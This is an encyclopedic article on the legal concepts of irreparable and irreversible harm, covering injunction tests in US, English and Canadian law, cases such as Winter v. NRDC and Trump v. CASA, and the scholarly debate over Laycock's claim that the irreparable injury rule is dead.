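# Irreparable harm and "serious or irreversible damage" standards in law

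## What the law means by irreparable and irreversible harm

Many legal systems treat a loss that nobody can undo differently from one that a wrongdoer can repair or pay for. They mostly describe the first kind as "irreparable" or "irreversible" harm. "Irreparable harm" comes from the law of court orders and means harm that a court's final judgment, usually an award of money, could not adequately put right. "Irreversible harm" is more common in environmental law and means harm after which the earlier state of things cannot return, or could return only over a very long time or at extreme cost. Lawyers often use the two terms interchangeably, which causes no problem for a felled ancient forest, because that loss fits both definitions, but does cause problems for losses that fit only one.

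Courts usually order compensation for harm after it happens. If a driver wrecks someone's car or a supplier fails to deliver, the victim can sue for damages, which is money the court orders the wrongdoer to pay. *The Inadequate Remedy at Law Prerequisite for an Injunction* (Rendleman, 1981) describes the aim as putting victims where they would have been without the injury. In practice, damages fall short of that aim. Courts value a loss at its market price, so attachment to a family home or a pet may count for nothing, and Rendleman notes that they treat a new business's lost profits as too speculative to award. Still, a large advantage of this system is that the court acts only after it has heard both sides in full.

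Damages fail as a remedy in some fairly predictable cases. If the victim is dead, relatives may receive money, but the person who lost most cannot. If a species is gone, no payment can bring it back, no market ever set a price for it, and it is unclear who could sue. Courts require anyone who sues to have standing, a sufficient personal stake in the dispute, and a loss that falls equally on everybody is a weak basis for it. If the defendant has no money, winning achieves very little. *The S.B. 8 Injunction and the Questionable Principle that Equity Acts Only* (2021), an essay on the blog Dorf on Law, compares relying on damages to skipping a vaccine and hoping that the hospital can treat the infection.

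An injunction is a court order that compels or forbids conduct. A court issues a final injunction after it has decided the merits, meaning who is legally right. A preliminary injunction comes earlier and lasts until the court decides the case, so it restrains someone whom no court has yet found to be in the wrong. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, calls this use of power before judgment unusual and justifies it mainly as a way to keep the court's options open. For example, if an owner demolishes a house during a lawsuit about it, the judge has nothing useful left to order at the end.

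### Why money comes first

The preference for damages began as a boundary between two sets of English courts. The common-law courts heard only claims that fitted a fixed list of writs, such as trespass or nuisance, and normally awarded money. People whose complaints did not fit petitioned the King's Chancellor. DiSarro (2012), in *A Farewell to Harms*, recounts how these petitions multiplied until the chancery worked much like a court, and how the common-law judges then protected their territory by making the chancery turn away anyone who had an adequate remedy at common law. The Chancellor's courts, known as the courts of equity, were left with injuries that the common law could not adequately address, which were called "irreparable".

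The First Congress carried the rule over into the Judiciary Act of 1789, which barred suits in equity wherever the common law offered a "plain, adequate and complete" remedy. The rule remained even after the federal courts merged their procedures for law and equity in 1938 and there were no longer two separate systems to keep apart.

Judges sometimes oversimplify the history of the irreparable injury rule. Gómez-Arostegui (2008), in *What History Teaches Us About Copyright Injunctions and the Inadequate-Remedy-At-Law Requirement*, argues that the English chancery treated damages as inadequate in all copyright cases, without requiring proof in each one. Scholars also disagree about whether the rule still matters. Laycock, in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, surveyed more than 1,400 cases and concluded that it no longer does, while Bray (2015), in *The Supreme Court and the New Equity*,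 counted eleven cases in which the U.S. Supreme Court had since further entrenched it.

### Four things that "irreparable" can mean

The irreparable harm test grew out of a dispute over jurisdiction, so it was unlikely to have a single definition. Crerar (1998), in *"The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule" in Canada*, complains of its "multiplicity of meanings" and blames them for confusion in the Canadian case law. At least four meanings are in use.

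Harm is irreparable in the most literal sense when nobody can physically undo the loss. For example, once a competitor has published a trade secret, no court order can make it secret again.

Another view is that harm is irreparable when money is no substitute for what the victim lost, even if a court could put a figure on it. Rendleman quotes a procedure casebook that describes awarding damages for school segregation and the mistreatment of prisoners as inappropriate, "perhaps unthinkable", although the monetary loss could be calculated fairly precisely. The objection is moral, because accepting payment as the remedy would let the wrongdoer buy the right to continue.

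Sometimes money could make up for a loss, but nobody can measure it. A firm that loses its reputation or its place in a market has suffered financially, but no one knows what it would otherwise have earned. Rendleman draws on the contracts scholar Anthony Kronman, who argued that courts order performance of a contract for something unique because they cannot learn enough about substitutes, at reasonable cost, to set damages without a high risk of awarding the victim too little. A jury that has to guess may also award far too much, so an injunction sometimes protects the defendant financially as well.

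Finally, harm can be irreparable because the victim might never recover the money. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025) concerned research grants that the government had cancelled and a lower court had restored. The government asked for a stay, an order suspending the lower court's judgment during the appeal. The justices wrote that losing money is not normally irreparable, but that it can be if the funds "cannot be recouped". The grant recipients had not promised to repay the money if they lost, and they had argued that they could not continue their research without it, which suggested that they would be unable to repay it. (The majority also thought that the lower court probably lacked jurisdiction over the grants.) Four months earlier, in *Department of Education v. California*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) had considered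 whether the recipients' own loss was irreparable. It was not, because the recipients had said that they could afford to keep their programmes running, and so they could sue for the withheld money later. The government thus benefited in both cases, although the recipients were short of money in one and solvent in the other. Both conclusions follow from the definition, but they show how much this fourth meaning depends on the parties' finances.

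In *RJR MacDonald Inc. v. Canada Attorney General* (1994), a challenge by tobacco companies to new regulations, the Supreme Court of Canada defined irreparable harm as harm that a court cannot quantify in money or cannot cure, usually because one party cannot collect damages from the other. Its examples of unquantifiable harm were the closure of a business, permanent loss of market share and permanent loss of natural resources. The last example fits less well, because an economist could put some figure on a lost forest even though the forest could not be recovered.

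The different meanings of irreparable harm call for different responses. Bray describes the "no-injunction bond", in which a defendant puts up security to cover whatever the plaintiff may lose while the case runs. A large enough bond completely solves the problem of an insolvent defendant and could make the injunction unnecessary. If the harm is hard to measure, a bond helps only as far as the court can settle on a figure. It doesn't help when money cannot replace what is lost, as with the forest.

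A loss can therefore be irreparable without being irreversible. The grant payments could be reversed by sending the same sum back, so the harm was irreparable only because the recipients probably would not have the funds. An irreversible loss, in turn, is often reparable. A cargo of wheat that burns is gone for good, but another cargo of the same grade has a known price, and a solvent defendant who pays it has repaired the loss. This depends on whether the thing lost is replaceable, and courts can change their view of what is. Land was long the standard example of something unique, until the Supreme Court of Canada questioned that assumption in a 1996 case that Crerar cites.

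Sunstein (2017) writes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that some harms seem to qualify as irreparable precisely because they are irreversible. He applies this idea to the environment, free speech, privacy and discrimination. Harms can also qualify as irreparable in law for other reasons.

According to the Supreme Court of Canada, "irreparable" describes the nature of the harm, not its magnitude, so the loss of a family pet could meet the test while a billion-dollar dispute between two solvent companies fails it. Irreparable harm does not guarantee an injunction, either. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), which Rendleman discusses, New York's highest court accepted that damages were inadequate for the neighbours of a polluting cement plant but still refused to stop the plant. An injunction would have cost the owner far more than the neighbours were losing, and the judges feared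 that the neighbours would use the threat of closure to extract a huge settlement.

### Four jobs that irreversibility does

Irreparable harm is best known as a condition for stopping conduct before judgment in a pending lawsuit. The applicant has the burden of proof, which is the duty to establish a disputed fact or lose. In Canada the applicant must show first that there is a serious question to be tried, then that refusing the order would cause irreparable harm, and finally that refusing it would do more harm than granting it. Only harm to the applicant's own interests counts at the second stage, and courts consider harm to the public at the third. English courts consider early on whether money would be an adequate remedy. In *American Cyanamid v. Ethicon* (1975), a patent dispute over catgut sutures, Lord Diplock said that if damages would be adequate and the defendant could pay them,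 a court should normally refuse an injunction however strong the claim appeared. Any order is provisional, and Bray stresses that the judge can revisit it as the evidence develops.

A government deciding whether to restrict a chemical may have no lawsuit or identified wrongdoer to consider, only a possible harm and incomplete science. In such cases, the threat of irreversible harm can trigger action under the precautionary principle. Under its most familiar version, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against some threatened harms, including irreversible ones. Sunstein treats this as paying a premium to keep things as they are while new information comes in, an idea economists call option value.

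The third job concerns timing. Sunstein finds the same concern with irreversibility in the National Environmental Policy Act, the U.S. statute under which federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. The study becomes a formality if an agency signs the contracts and pours the concrete first, so the law limits the agency's commitments until the review is finished. At this stage, the law guards against an irreversible decision, which may come years before any irreversible damage.

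Finally, irreversibility can be a reason to require stricter procedure or to ban an act. The death penalty is the standard example. A state can release a wrongly imprisoned person and pay some compensation for the lost years, but it cannot undo an execution, so the safeguards have to come beforehand. A ban goes further than stricter procedure because it leaves no room to weigh the act's benefits against its harm. Some judges and lawyers now argue that international law should ban massive, irreversible environmental damage outright.

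The four uses place the burden of uncertainty very differently. In a lawsuit, the party who fears the harm has to prove it, so weak evidence counts against that party. Under the precautionary principle, those who would rather wait can't use weak evidence as an excuse. Uncertainty about harm matters much less under a rule about premature commitments, because a challenger can point to an unfinished review without proving that the project would do any damage. The table describes each use in general terms, and the details vary between legal systems.

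| Use of irreversibility | Who must show what | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for stopping conduct while a case is pending | The applicant must show an arguable or likely claim, irreparable harm without the order, and a balance of harms in favour of it | The court may freeze the conduct until judgment, and may later change or lift the order |
| Trigger for acting under scientific uncertainty | Whoever relies on the principle must point to a threat of serious or irreversible damage, without full scientific proof | Uncertainty no longer justifies delay, though the choice of measure stays open |
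| Limit on commitments before a review is finished | The challenger must show that the agency or developer is making a commitment that it could not take back, with the review still incomplete | The commitment has to wait, and the project may still go ahead after the review |
| Reason for stricter procedure or outright prohibition | For stricter procedure, the state must satisfy extra safeguards before it acts; for a ban, the party invoking it must show that the conduct falls within it | The state may not act until it has met the safeguards; under a ban, no benefit can justify the act |

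## The irreparable-harm test for preliminary injunctions

Federal lawsuits in the United States often take years, and a contractor can clear a forest in weeks. A group that sues to save the forest therefore usually asks for a preliminary injunction. To get one, it must show four things: that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm before the court can decide, that the balance of hardships favours an order, and that an order would serve the public interest. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test in this form in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Two years earlier, it had adopted a similar test for permanent injunctions in *eBay v. MercExchange*.

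### How a judge works through the four parts

Most judges begin with the merits, and they have to predict who will win before much of the evidence is available. In a challenge to a government permit, for instance, the plaintiff may wait months for the internal emails that would show whether officials ignored a problem. Courts have used various formulas for how strong the case must look, from a "reasonable possibility" of success to a "substantial probability". *An Empirical Look at Preliminary Injunctions in Challenges Under Environmental Protection Laws* (Sibley and Caulder, 2017) quotes the leading treatise for the view that these formulas differ mostly in wording.

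The plaintiff has to show that irreparable harm would probably happen before the final judgment. Death is the clearest example, as when a prisoner challenges the method of a planned execution. The loss of a constitutional right usually qualifies too. If officials wrongly turn a voter away, no later ruling can let her vote in an election that is over. Environmental damage normally qualifies, as do financial losses that the plaintiff could never recover or that would bankrupt a business before the case ended. An unpaid invoice or a lost salary normally does not.

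The balance of hardships compares what the plaintiff would lose without an injunction with what the defendant would lose under one. Ordinary financial loss counts here, so a pipeline company's idle crews and broken contracts weigh against an injunction, even though the company could not have obtained an injunction to prevent that kind of loss. To offset this imbalance, the federal rules require successful applicants to post security, which covers the defendant's costs if the injunction was wrongly granted.

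Under the public-interest part of the test, judges consider how an injunction would affect people outside the lawsuit. Morath (2013) writes in *A Mild Winter* that this part had effectively fallen out of use before 2008. She worries that it lets judges rule as they like, and calls it the "wild card", a term she takes from an appeals court.

### *Winter* and the Navy's sonar

The U.S. Navy trains off southern California with mid-frequency active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echoes. The Navy considers it the only reliable way to find modern diesel-electric submarines, which run almost silently. At least 37 species of marine mammals live in the same waters. Environmental groups argued that the sonar could permanently deafen whales and cause them to strand.

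In February 2007 the Navy finished a 293-page environmental assessment and concluded that 14 planned exercises would have no significant effect on the environment. It started the exercises the same day. If correct, its conclusion excused it from writing the much fuller environmental impact statement that the National Environmental Policy Act requires for major projects. The Natural Resources Defense Council and other plaintiffs sued, arguing that the Navy should have written the full statement first.

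The district court initially banned the sonar from the exercises. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found the ban too broad, so the district court replaced it with six restrictions. The Navy objected to two of them. One required it to shut down the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards of a ship, instead of the 200 yards it already observed. The other required it to cut the sonar's power by 75% when layers of water at different temperatures trapped sound near the surface, a condition that submarine crews use to hide.

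The Ninth Circuit upheld both restrictions. It found that the plaintiffs would probably win, and under its precedents a plaintiff with a strong case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, called that standard "too lenient". He reasoned that the Supreme Court's earlier cases had required likely harm, and that a preliminary injunction is an extraordinary remedy requiring a clear showing, which a possibility of harm cannot supply. He did not say how probable harm must be to count as "likely".

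The stricter wording probably did not decide the case. The district court had found irreparable harm to a "near certainty", and Roberts questioned only whether that finding still held with the four accepted restrictions in place. He ruled that the plaintiffs lost on the balance of hardships and the public interest even if they had shown irreparable harm.

The majority relied most here on the Navy's own judgment, giving "great deference" to senior officers, including the Chief of Naval Operations, who stated that crews could not train realistically under the two restrictions. The Ninth Circuit had dismissed these fears as speculative because the Navy had never tried training that way. Roberts replied that the same is true of almost any order that changes a defendant's conduct. He also would not make the Navy wait until its training had failed before it could ask for relief: "By then it may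 be too late." Environmental plaintiffs make a similar argument about harm to whales, but because they carry the burden of proof, they had to show that their harm was likely, while the Navy only had to make its fears credible.

The justices also read the Navy's figures differently. The assessment predicted 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and about 170,000 disturbances of their behaviour. Of the injuries, 436 were to Cuvier's beaked whales, and perhaps only 1,121 of those whales lived off the entire West Coast. The Navy's computer model had not predicted any permanent injury to beaked whales, but the Navy counted each predicted exposure of these whales as an injury, as a precaution, because they spend little time at the surface and are hard to study. The majority cited the model's milder results. Justice Ginsburg pointed to evidence that beaked whales are especially sensitive to sonar,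 and accepted the higher figures as stated.

Ginsburg's dissent, which Justice Souter joined, first objected to the timing of the Navy's impact statement. The Navy had by then agreed to write one, but it expected to finish in January 2009, a month after the last exercise. She then defended what courts call a sliding scale, under which a judge may accept a lower likelihood of harm if the plaintiff is very likely to win. She thought this suited environmental review particularly well, because the missing study is meant to show how much harm there will be. If plaintiffs had to prove the harm first, the government would benefit from not having studied it. She did not argue that an unlikely harm could justify an injunction if it was severe enough, and she thought substantial harm was likely in this case anyway.

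Justice Breyer agreed that the two restrictions should be lifted, largely because the district court had never explained why it rejected the officers' evidence. But he would have kept modified conditions in place until the Navy finished the statement.

Roberts also noted that the Navy had trained with sonar in these waters for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal, so the training was not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". Ginsburg disputed that because the Navy now wanted the option of running two major exercises at once. Plaintiffs might cite Roberts's remark to argue that a new type of activity calls for less proof, but the Court did not say how much less.

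### The sliding scale after *Winter*

Roberts listed the four requirements without saying whether a strong showing on one could make up for a weak showing on another. Ginsburg wrote that she did not believe the Court had rejected that approach, known as the sliding scale, and the federal appeals courts have disagreed about it since. The Fourth Circuit dropped its sliding scale in 2009 and the Tenth Circuit did the same in 2016, so plaintiffs in those courts must satisfy each requirement separately. The Second, Seventh and Ninth Circuits kept a sliding scale.

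The best-known example is the Ninth Circuit's *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), a challenge to logging in a national forest. The court held that a plaintiff can obtain an injunction by raising "serious questions" about the merits, which is less than showing a likely win, if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favour. The plaintiff must still show that irreparable harm is likely and that an order would serve the public interest. This approach is appealing in a logging case because the judge can often tell which mistake would be permanent before knowing enough to say who is right. A later ruling cannot restore trees felled under an unlawful permit, while a timber company that wins after a delay has mostly lost time and money.

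Ginsburg described relaxing the requirement that harm be likely, whereas the *Cottrell* test accepts a weaker case on the merits. The plaintiff must still show that harm is likely, as *Winter* requires, so someone who can show only a small chance of an enormous loss has trouble getting a preliminary injunction in every circuit.

Supporters of the flexible test argue that nobody can reliably predict the outcome of a novel case in its first weeks. They also worry that a judge who refuses an injunction will later be reluctant to rule for the plaintiff, since that would mean admitting that the refusal had let the harm happen. Sibley and Caulder, who litigate energy and environmental cases at a corporate law firm, argue for a strict test. A permit often comes after years of costly review, and many contracts and investments may depend on it, so they say businesses need to know how easily a court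 can suspend it. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, also read *Winter* strictly in 2009. Because of this disagreement, the test varies by region, and a group trying to stop logging faces a harder one in Utah than in Arizona.

### English courts ask about money first

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, set out a different order of questions in *American Cyanamid*, a 1975 patent case about sutures. The applicant first has to show only that there is a serious question to be tried. The Court of Appeal had refused the patent owner an injunction because it thought the infringement case too weak at that stage. The House of Lords restored the injunction, reasoning that judges should not try to resolve conflicting evidence and difficult points of law before trial.

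The court next considers whether damages would be adequate for each side. If Lord Diplock's rule on adequate damages does not defeat the application, the judge considers the defendant's possible loss. An applicant normally has to promise to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to have been unjustified, and the judge asks whether that promise would cover the loss. When the adequacy of compensation is in doubt for both sides, the judge weighs the wider "balance of convenience". The judge considers the strength of each side's case last, and only if the other considerations are close.

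An English applicant with an uncertain claim can therefore obtain an injunction if money would compensate the defendant but not the applicant. This is close to the sliding scale. The English test might still have made little difference in *Winter*. Money could not restore a whale's hearing, and no environmental charity could compensate a country for a badly trained fleet, so an English judge would have had to weigh the balance of convenience and would have faced much the same choice as the Supreme Court.

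### How often environmental plaintiffs succeed

Morath found that federal trial courts refused preliminary injunctions in environmental cases about as often after *Winter* as before it, although many environmental lawyers had expected the ruling to make injunctions rarer. Morath compared 33 decisions from the three years before the ruling with 41 from the three years after it, all on requests by environmental groups or similar plaintiffs for a preliminary injunction against a government body. Courts refused 51.5% of the requests before *Winter* and 53.6% after it. Full grants fell from 39.4% to 29.3%, but partial grants rose from 9.1% to 17%.

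Sibley and Caulder found a lower success rate over a longer period. They collected 131 trial-court decisions from November 2008 to early 2017 and found that 29% were grants, counting each partial grant as half. Their figure for 2009 to 2011 was 43%, which fits Morath's results, and most of the decline came later. The rate fell to 5% in 2014 and was back at 30% in 2016, but it was bound to vary widely with only 10 to 22 cases a year.

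Sibley and Caulder also compared the two versions of the test. Courts that applied the strict version granted 23% of requests, and courts that used a sliding scale granted 29%. They think this difference matters, but the strict group contained only 20 cases, and one or two different rulings would have closed the gap.

Both studies draw on legal databases, so they miss some decisions, such as refusals that judges announced in court without a written opinion. They also cannot count plaintiffs who never asked for an injunction. One environmental lawyer told Morath that many groups had stopped seeking preliminary injunctions because *Winter* had made them harder to get. Morath, however, counted more requests after the ruling than before. Still, if only the strongest cases now reach a judge, the success rate could hold steady even if the test has become harder to meet.

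### When the government claims irreparable harm

Governments also ask for emergency relief, usually a stay during an appeal after a lower court has blocked a policy. The test for a stay, which the Supreme Court set out in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), closely resembles the one for an injunction. The applicant must make a strong showing of likely success and show irreparable injury without the stay. The court also considers the harm to other parties and the public interest.

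The government easily met the irreparable-injury requirement in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025). President Trump had issued an executive order narrowing birthright citizenship. Individuals, organisations and states filed three lawsuits, and the lower courts issued universal injunctions, which stopped the government from applying the order to anyone, including people who had not sued. The justices held, by six votes to three, that such injunctions likely exceed the courts' powers (SCOTUSblog, 2025). They suspended the injunctions only to the extent that they were broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. They did not decide whether the executive order was constitutional.

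Justice Barrett's majority opinion dealt with irreparable harm in a couple of sentences. She wrote that a universal injunction improperly intrudes on another branch of government and prevents it from enforcing its policies against people outside the case, and that this is "enough to justify interim relief". Earlier opinions by individual justices supported her. In *Maryland v. King*, for example, Roberts had written that a state suffers a form of irreparable injury whenever a court stops it from carrying out its laws. This view has some logic, because if a court wrongly blocks a policy for two years, the government receives no damages and cannot recover the lost time.

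In *Whose irreparable harm?*, a column written two weeks after the ruling, Shapiro (2025) argues that the precedents do not go that far. In each of them, the justices had also found some concrete harm. Roberts described ongoing damage to law enforcement in the Maryland case, where the state court had struck down the collection of DNA from people charged with violent crimes. In a 1993 immigration case, Justice O'Connor relied partly on the administrative burden of processing applications, as the injunction required. The citizenship injunctions, by contrast, required the government to do nothing. Shapiro's main objection is that if an improper injunction is automatically an irreparable harm, the government meets the second part of the test whenever it meets the first, so it only has to show that it is likely to win.

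Justice Sotomayor criticised a rule under which the President suffers irreparable harm "whenever he cannot do something he wants to do". Justice Jackson objected to the double standard, since other applicants must show more than annoyance at obeying an order they dislike. Shapiro also criticises the majority for never considering infants who might become stateless and deportable at birth. The majority reasoned that the plaintiffs would lose nothing, because the lower courts would still decide what complete relief for them required. Shapiro accepts that this could excuse the Court for leaving the wider balance of harms to the lower courts, but she does not think it excuses the Court's treatment of irreparable harm.

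It is unclear how far the CASA reasoning extends. The key passage concerns injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit, so a court could limit the reasoning to those injunctions. Shapiro suspects that the justices have been applying the same lenient standard more widely, in emergency orders such as *Trump v. AFGE* (2025), which concerned planned cuts to the federal workforce. This is hard to confirm because the Court barely explained many of these orders.

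The August 2025 research-grant ruling, *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, has a stronger basis than *CASA*. The justices identified a specific loss, money that the government would probably never recover. A private applicant could make the same argument but could not use the reasoning in *CASA*, which depends on the applicant being a branch of government. *CASA* also differs sharply from *Winter*, where the government had filed detailed statements from its admirals about which parts of the training would suffer and why.

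## Is the irreparable injury rule dead or incoherent?

*Winter* and *Nken* both treat irreparable harm as a real hurdle for the applicant. Laycock argued, in a 1990 article and then in his survey of more than 1,400 cases, that it is almost never a hurdle when a plaintiff who has already won asks for a permanent injunction. He wrote that "damages are never adequate unless the court wants them to be". In his account, judges recited the rule all the time but never found damages adequate when they wanted to grant a permanent injunction.

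### How courts get around the rule

Courts avoid the rule by how they define an "adequate" remedy. Laycock found that they treat damages as adequate only if the plaintiff can use the money to replace exactly what was lost. Money can replace ordinary goods with a ready market, such as wheat, but not land, a vote, clean water or a family heirloom. The rule therefore limits plaintiffs to damages mainly in cases where hardly any of them would want an injunction. A miller who needs wheat this week can get it much faster from another supplier than by suing the one who failed to deliver.

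Courts do refuse permanent injunctions, and they often say the plaintiff had an adequate remedy. Laycock thinks they usually have some other reason, and several chapters of his book sort these reasons into types. One type is deference to another authority. In *Younger v. Harris* (1971), a man facing prosecution in California asked a federal court to stop the case. The Supreme Court cited the rule when it refused, but it gave more weight to respect for the state courts.

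Another reason is that an injunction may give the plaintiff too much. Courts have traditionally refused an injunction that would cost the defendant far more than it would benefit the plaintiff, although Bray notes that they normally refuse only when the defendant acted in good faith. *Boomer*, the cement-plant case, fits Laycock's account fairly well, because the court based its refusal mainly on the cost of an injunction rather than the adequacy of damages.

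If Laycock is right, the rule mostly hides the real reasons for courts' decisions. A plaintiff who loses because she "had an adequate remedy" cannot tell whether she needed better evidence of her losses or should have gone to a different court. In *The Triumph of Equity*, Laycock (1993) called the division between legal and equitable remedies a "dysfunctional proxy for a series of functional choices". He would replace the rule with a set of narrower ones.

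Most American specialists in remedies came to agree with Laycock. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics that publishes influential summaries of the law, dropped the requirement for restitution claims in 2011 and called it "antiquated" and "spurious". Laycock is one of the two lead drafters of the Institute's summary of remedies for torts. The Institute's *Torts Remedies* (2025) lists a draft on injunctions from that year.

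Rendleman objected that Laycock had paid too little attention to contempt, the power to fine or jail people who disobey an injunction. Someone who fails to pay damages usually risks only property, so judges have a reason besides the old rivalry between courts to prefer damages. DiSarro adds that the rule protects the right to a jury. The U.S. Constitution guarantees civil juries only for the kinds of claim that common-law courts used to hear, and a plaintiff with a free choice of remedy could avoid a jury by asking for an injunction. Federal courts can limit this problem by letting a jury settle the disputed facts first. Both objections give reasons to keep some preference for damages, but neither shows that judges were applying one. Rendleman later described his disagreement with Laycock as extremely narrow.

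### Why preliminary injunctions are different

Laycock did not extend his argument to preliminary injunctions. He accepted that the rule matters there, partly because courts have a strong policy against granting relief before judgment. The judge also compares an injunction now with everything the court could still order later, including a permanent injunction, whereas the choice at the end of a case is between an injunction and damages.

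Suppose a neighbour builds a wall on someone else's land. Damages are inadequate because land is hard to replace, so the owner would probably get a permanent injunction. She may still fail to get a preliminary one, because the court can order the neighbour to pull the wall down at the end of the case. If the neighbour is about to cut down her 300-year-old oak, no later order can restore it, so she needs a preliminary injunction. Judge Richard Posner suggested in 1992 that courts should keep the word "irreparable" for harm like the loss of the oak, which a final judgment cannot put right.

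Some scholars doubt even the exception. Brooks (2023) argues that preliminary hearings are different because the court can reconsider later, and he proposes a new test based on that.

DiSarro reports that most federal appeals courts also presume irreparable injury when a plaintiff claims a violation of constitutional rights. An injunction then depends largely on whether the plaintiff is likely to win. Shapiro identified the same problem in *CASA*, but here the presumption helps people suing the government. On this evidence, the rule may be weaker before judgment than Laycock thought.

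DiSarro wants courts to stop presuming irreparable harm in constitutional cases. He argues that this would match how they treat damages, which they do not presume for constitutional wrongs. He also worries that judges make preliminary rulings quickly and on incomplete evidence, yet these rulings often settle the matter in practice because more than 95% of these cases end before trial. A plaintiff who cannot prove irreparable harm could still ask for a declaratory judgment, in which the court states that the government acted unconstitutionally but does not order it to do anything. To make that a real alternative, DiSarro would have courts award legal fees to plaintiffs who win only a declaration, as they do to those who win injunctions.

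DiSarro suspects that judges like the presumption because a close look would show that many violations do little or no harm. He points to the many successful civil-rights plaintiffs who receive only nominal damages. This is weak evidence, because a jury may award one dollar when it sees no harm or when it sees serious harm it cannot price. He is more convincing when he says that plaintiffs with an obvious irreparable loss, such as a voter turned away on election day, would not need the presumption.

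The hard cases involve small harms. A pupil who has to sit through a short official prayer each morning loses no money, and money would be a strange remedy. DiSarro would ask whether the harm is "substantial enough" for an injunction. Canadian judges would leave that question to the balancing stage.

### The Supreme Court brings the rule back

In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent owner sought a permanent injunction although it did not use its invention in the market where the infringer was selling. The justices unanimously held that an injunction should not follow more or less automatically from proof of infringement. A plaintiff must also show that its injury is irreparable, that legal remedies such as damages are inadequate, that the balance of hardships justifies an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

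The opinion called this the "traditional" test, which surprised specialists. Bray quotes Rendleman's remark that they "had never heard of the four-point test". Courts did have a well-known four-part test for preliminary injunctions, and several scholars suspect the Supreme Court borrowed from it. If so, the Court took a requirement that makes sense before judgment and applied it to permanent injunctions, where Laycock had found it no longer mattered. The test also made plaintiffs address the balance of hardships, which defendants had usually had to raise.

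The new test was an obstacle for some patent owners. A company that earns its income from licence fees has already put a price on its invention, so it can hardly argue that money would not compensate it. Laycock's supporters could reply that the judges were really worried about firms using the threat of an injunction to demand exorbitant fees. Justice Kennedy raised that concern in a separate opinion, and it is close to what worried the court in *Boomer*.

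*Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) made clear that the test applies beyond patents. The Department of Agriculture had approved genetically engineered alfalfa without first writing the environmental impact statement that the National Environmental Policy Act required. A trial judge annulled the approval, restricted planting, and barred the department from giving even a partial approval until it finished the statement. The Supreme Court left the annulment in place but lifted the rest. It reasoned that the conventional growers who had sued faced no irreparable injury from a partial approval that did not yet exist, because they could sue again if the department granted one. This is reasonable as long as the growers can return to court before any pollen spreads.

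Both rulings are among the eleven in which Bray finds that the Supreme Court entrenched the old requirement, but most of the eleven do not directly contradict Laycock. *Winter* and *Nken* concern relief before judgment, where Laycock accepted that the rule mattered. Others are about what counts as an equitable remedy. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), for instance, investors claimed more than $80 million from a nearly insolvent company that seemed to be moving its assets out of their reach. They had a good argument that they would never collect, but five of the nine justices refused to let federal courts freeze the assets, because English equity courts had issued no such orders in 1789. Only *eBay* and *Monsanto* directly apply the irreparable-injury requirement to permanent injunctions.

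Bray counted 1,747 federal opinions citing *eBay* by April 2015, but found just 14 citations in state courts, which hear most American lawsuits. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit reversed a trial judge for failing to apply the *eBay* test, although a year earlier it had said it was undecided whether every type of case requires proof of irreparable harm. Citation counts don't measure how often the requirement changed the result. Laycock argued that judges cite the rule without relying on it, and only a new survey of outcomes could show whether that is still true.

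Laycock's descriptive claim is therefore well supported for the permanent injunctions he studied and may still hold in many state courts. It no longer reliably describes federal law, where a plaintiff who does not show irreparable injury can lose on appeal.

This leaves open whether the rule is good. Bray thinks the justices' version of history is artificial but useful, because many statutes authorise "equitable relief" and judges need a fairly stable idea of what that means. He also agrees with the critics that the Supreme Court has never properly justified keeping the old division.

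### One phrase for several kinds of loss

The charge of incoherence would stand even if the rule decided every case, because courts use the same word, "irreparable", for losses that are unmeasurable, uncollectable or physically final. A teaching note in Open Casebook's *A. L. K. Corp. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* groups losses that are nearly impossible to quantify with the loss of a life or limb and losses for which the law bars compensation. The last two have little in common, since a legislature could make a loss reparable by requiring the government to pay for it, but no statute could make a lost leg reparable.

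Sidak (2017), in *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?*, examines each of the meanings in business disputes, mostly using patents. He finds it hard to believe that economists cannot measure the loss of a brand or market share, given the data and computing power they now have. Courts already estimate the royalty that a patent owner and an infringer would have negotiated, though the result is approximate, like most damages awards. The infringer would pay at most the extra profit it makes from the invention compared with the next best legal alternative, and the owner would accept no less than what it gives up by granting the licence.

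Sidak is persuasive about established products with years of sales data. But his main evidence is that courts rely on economic experts and have strict standards for admitting their testimony. This shows that estimates are available, but not that they are accurate. Estimates are likely to be worst for new firms, which have no sales record.

He is also unconvinced that an infringer's inability to pay makes harm irreparable. The patent owner becomes a creditor in the bankruptcy and might end up owning the infringer. In one Californian trade-secret case, the victim won a billion-dollar verdict and settled for damages, a stake in the other company and the removal of its chief executive. But this helps only if the infringer has a business worth taking over. It would not have helped the investors in *Grupo Mexicano* if the assets had gone by the time they won.

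Sidak prefers a different definition, under which harm is irreparable when it destroys value instead of just moving it from one party to another. If an infringer gains $5 million from using a patent and the owner loses $8 million, no royalty would satisfy both, and the two firms together are $3 million worse off (leaving aside the effect on customers). This is a sensible reason to stop the infringement. However, a solvent infringer who pays the full $8 million has repaired the owner's loss, so Sidak's definition doesn't address whether money can compensate the owner, which is what courts usually ask.

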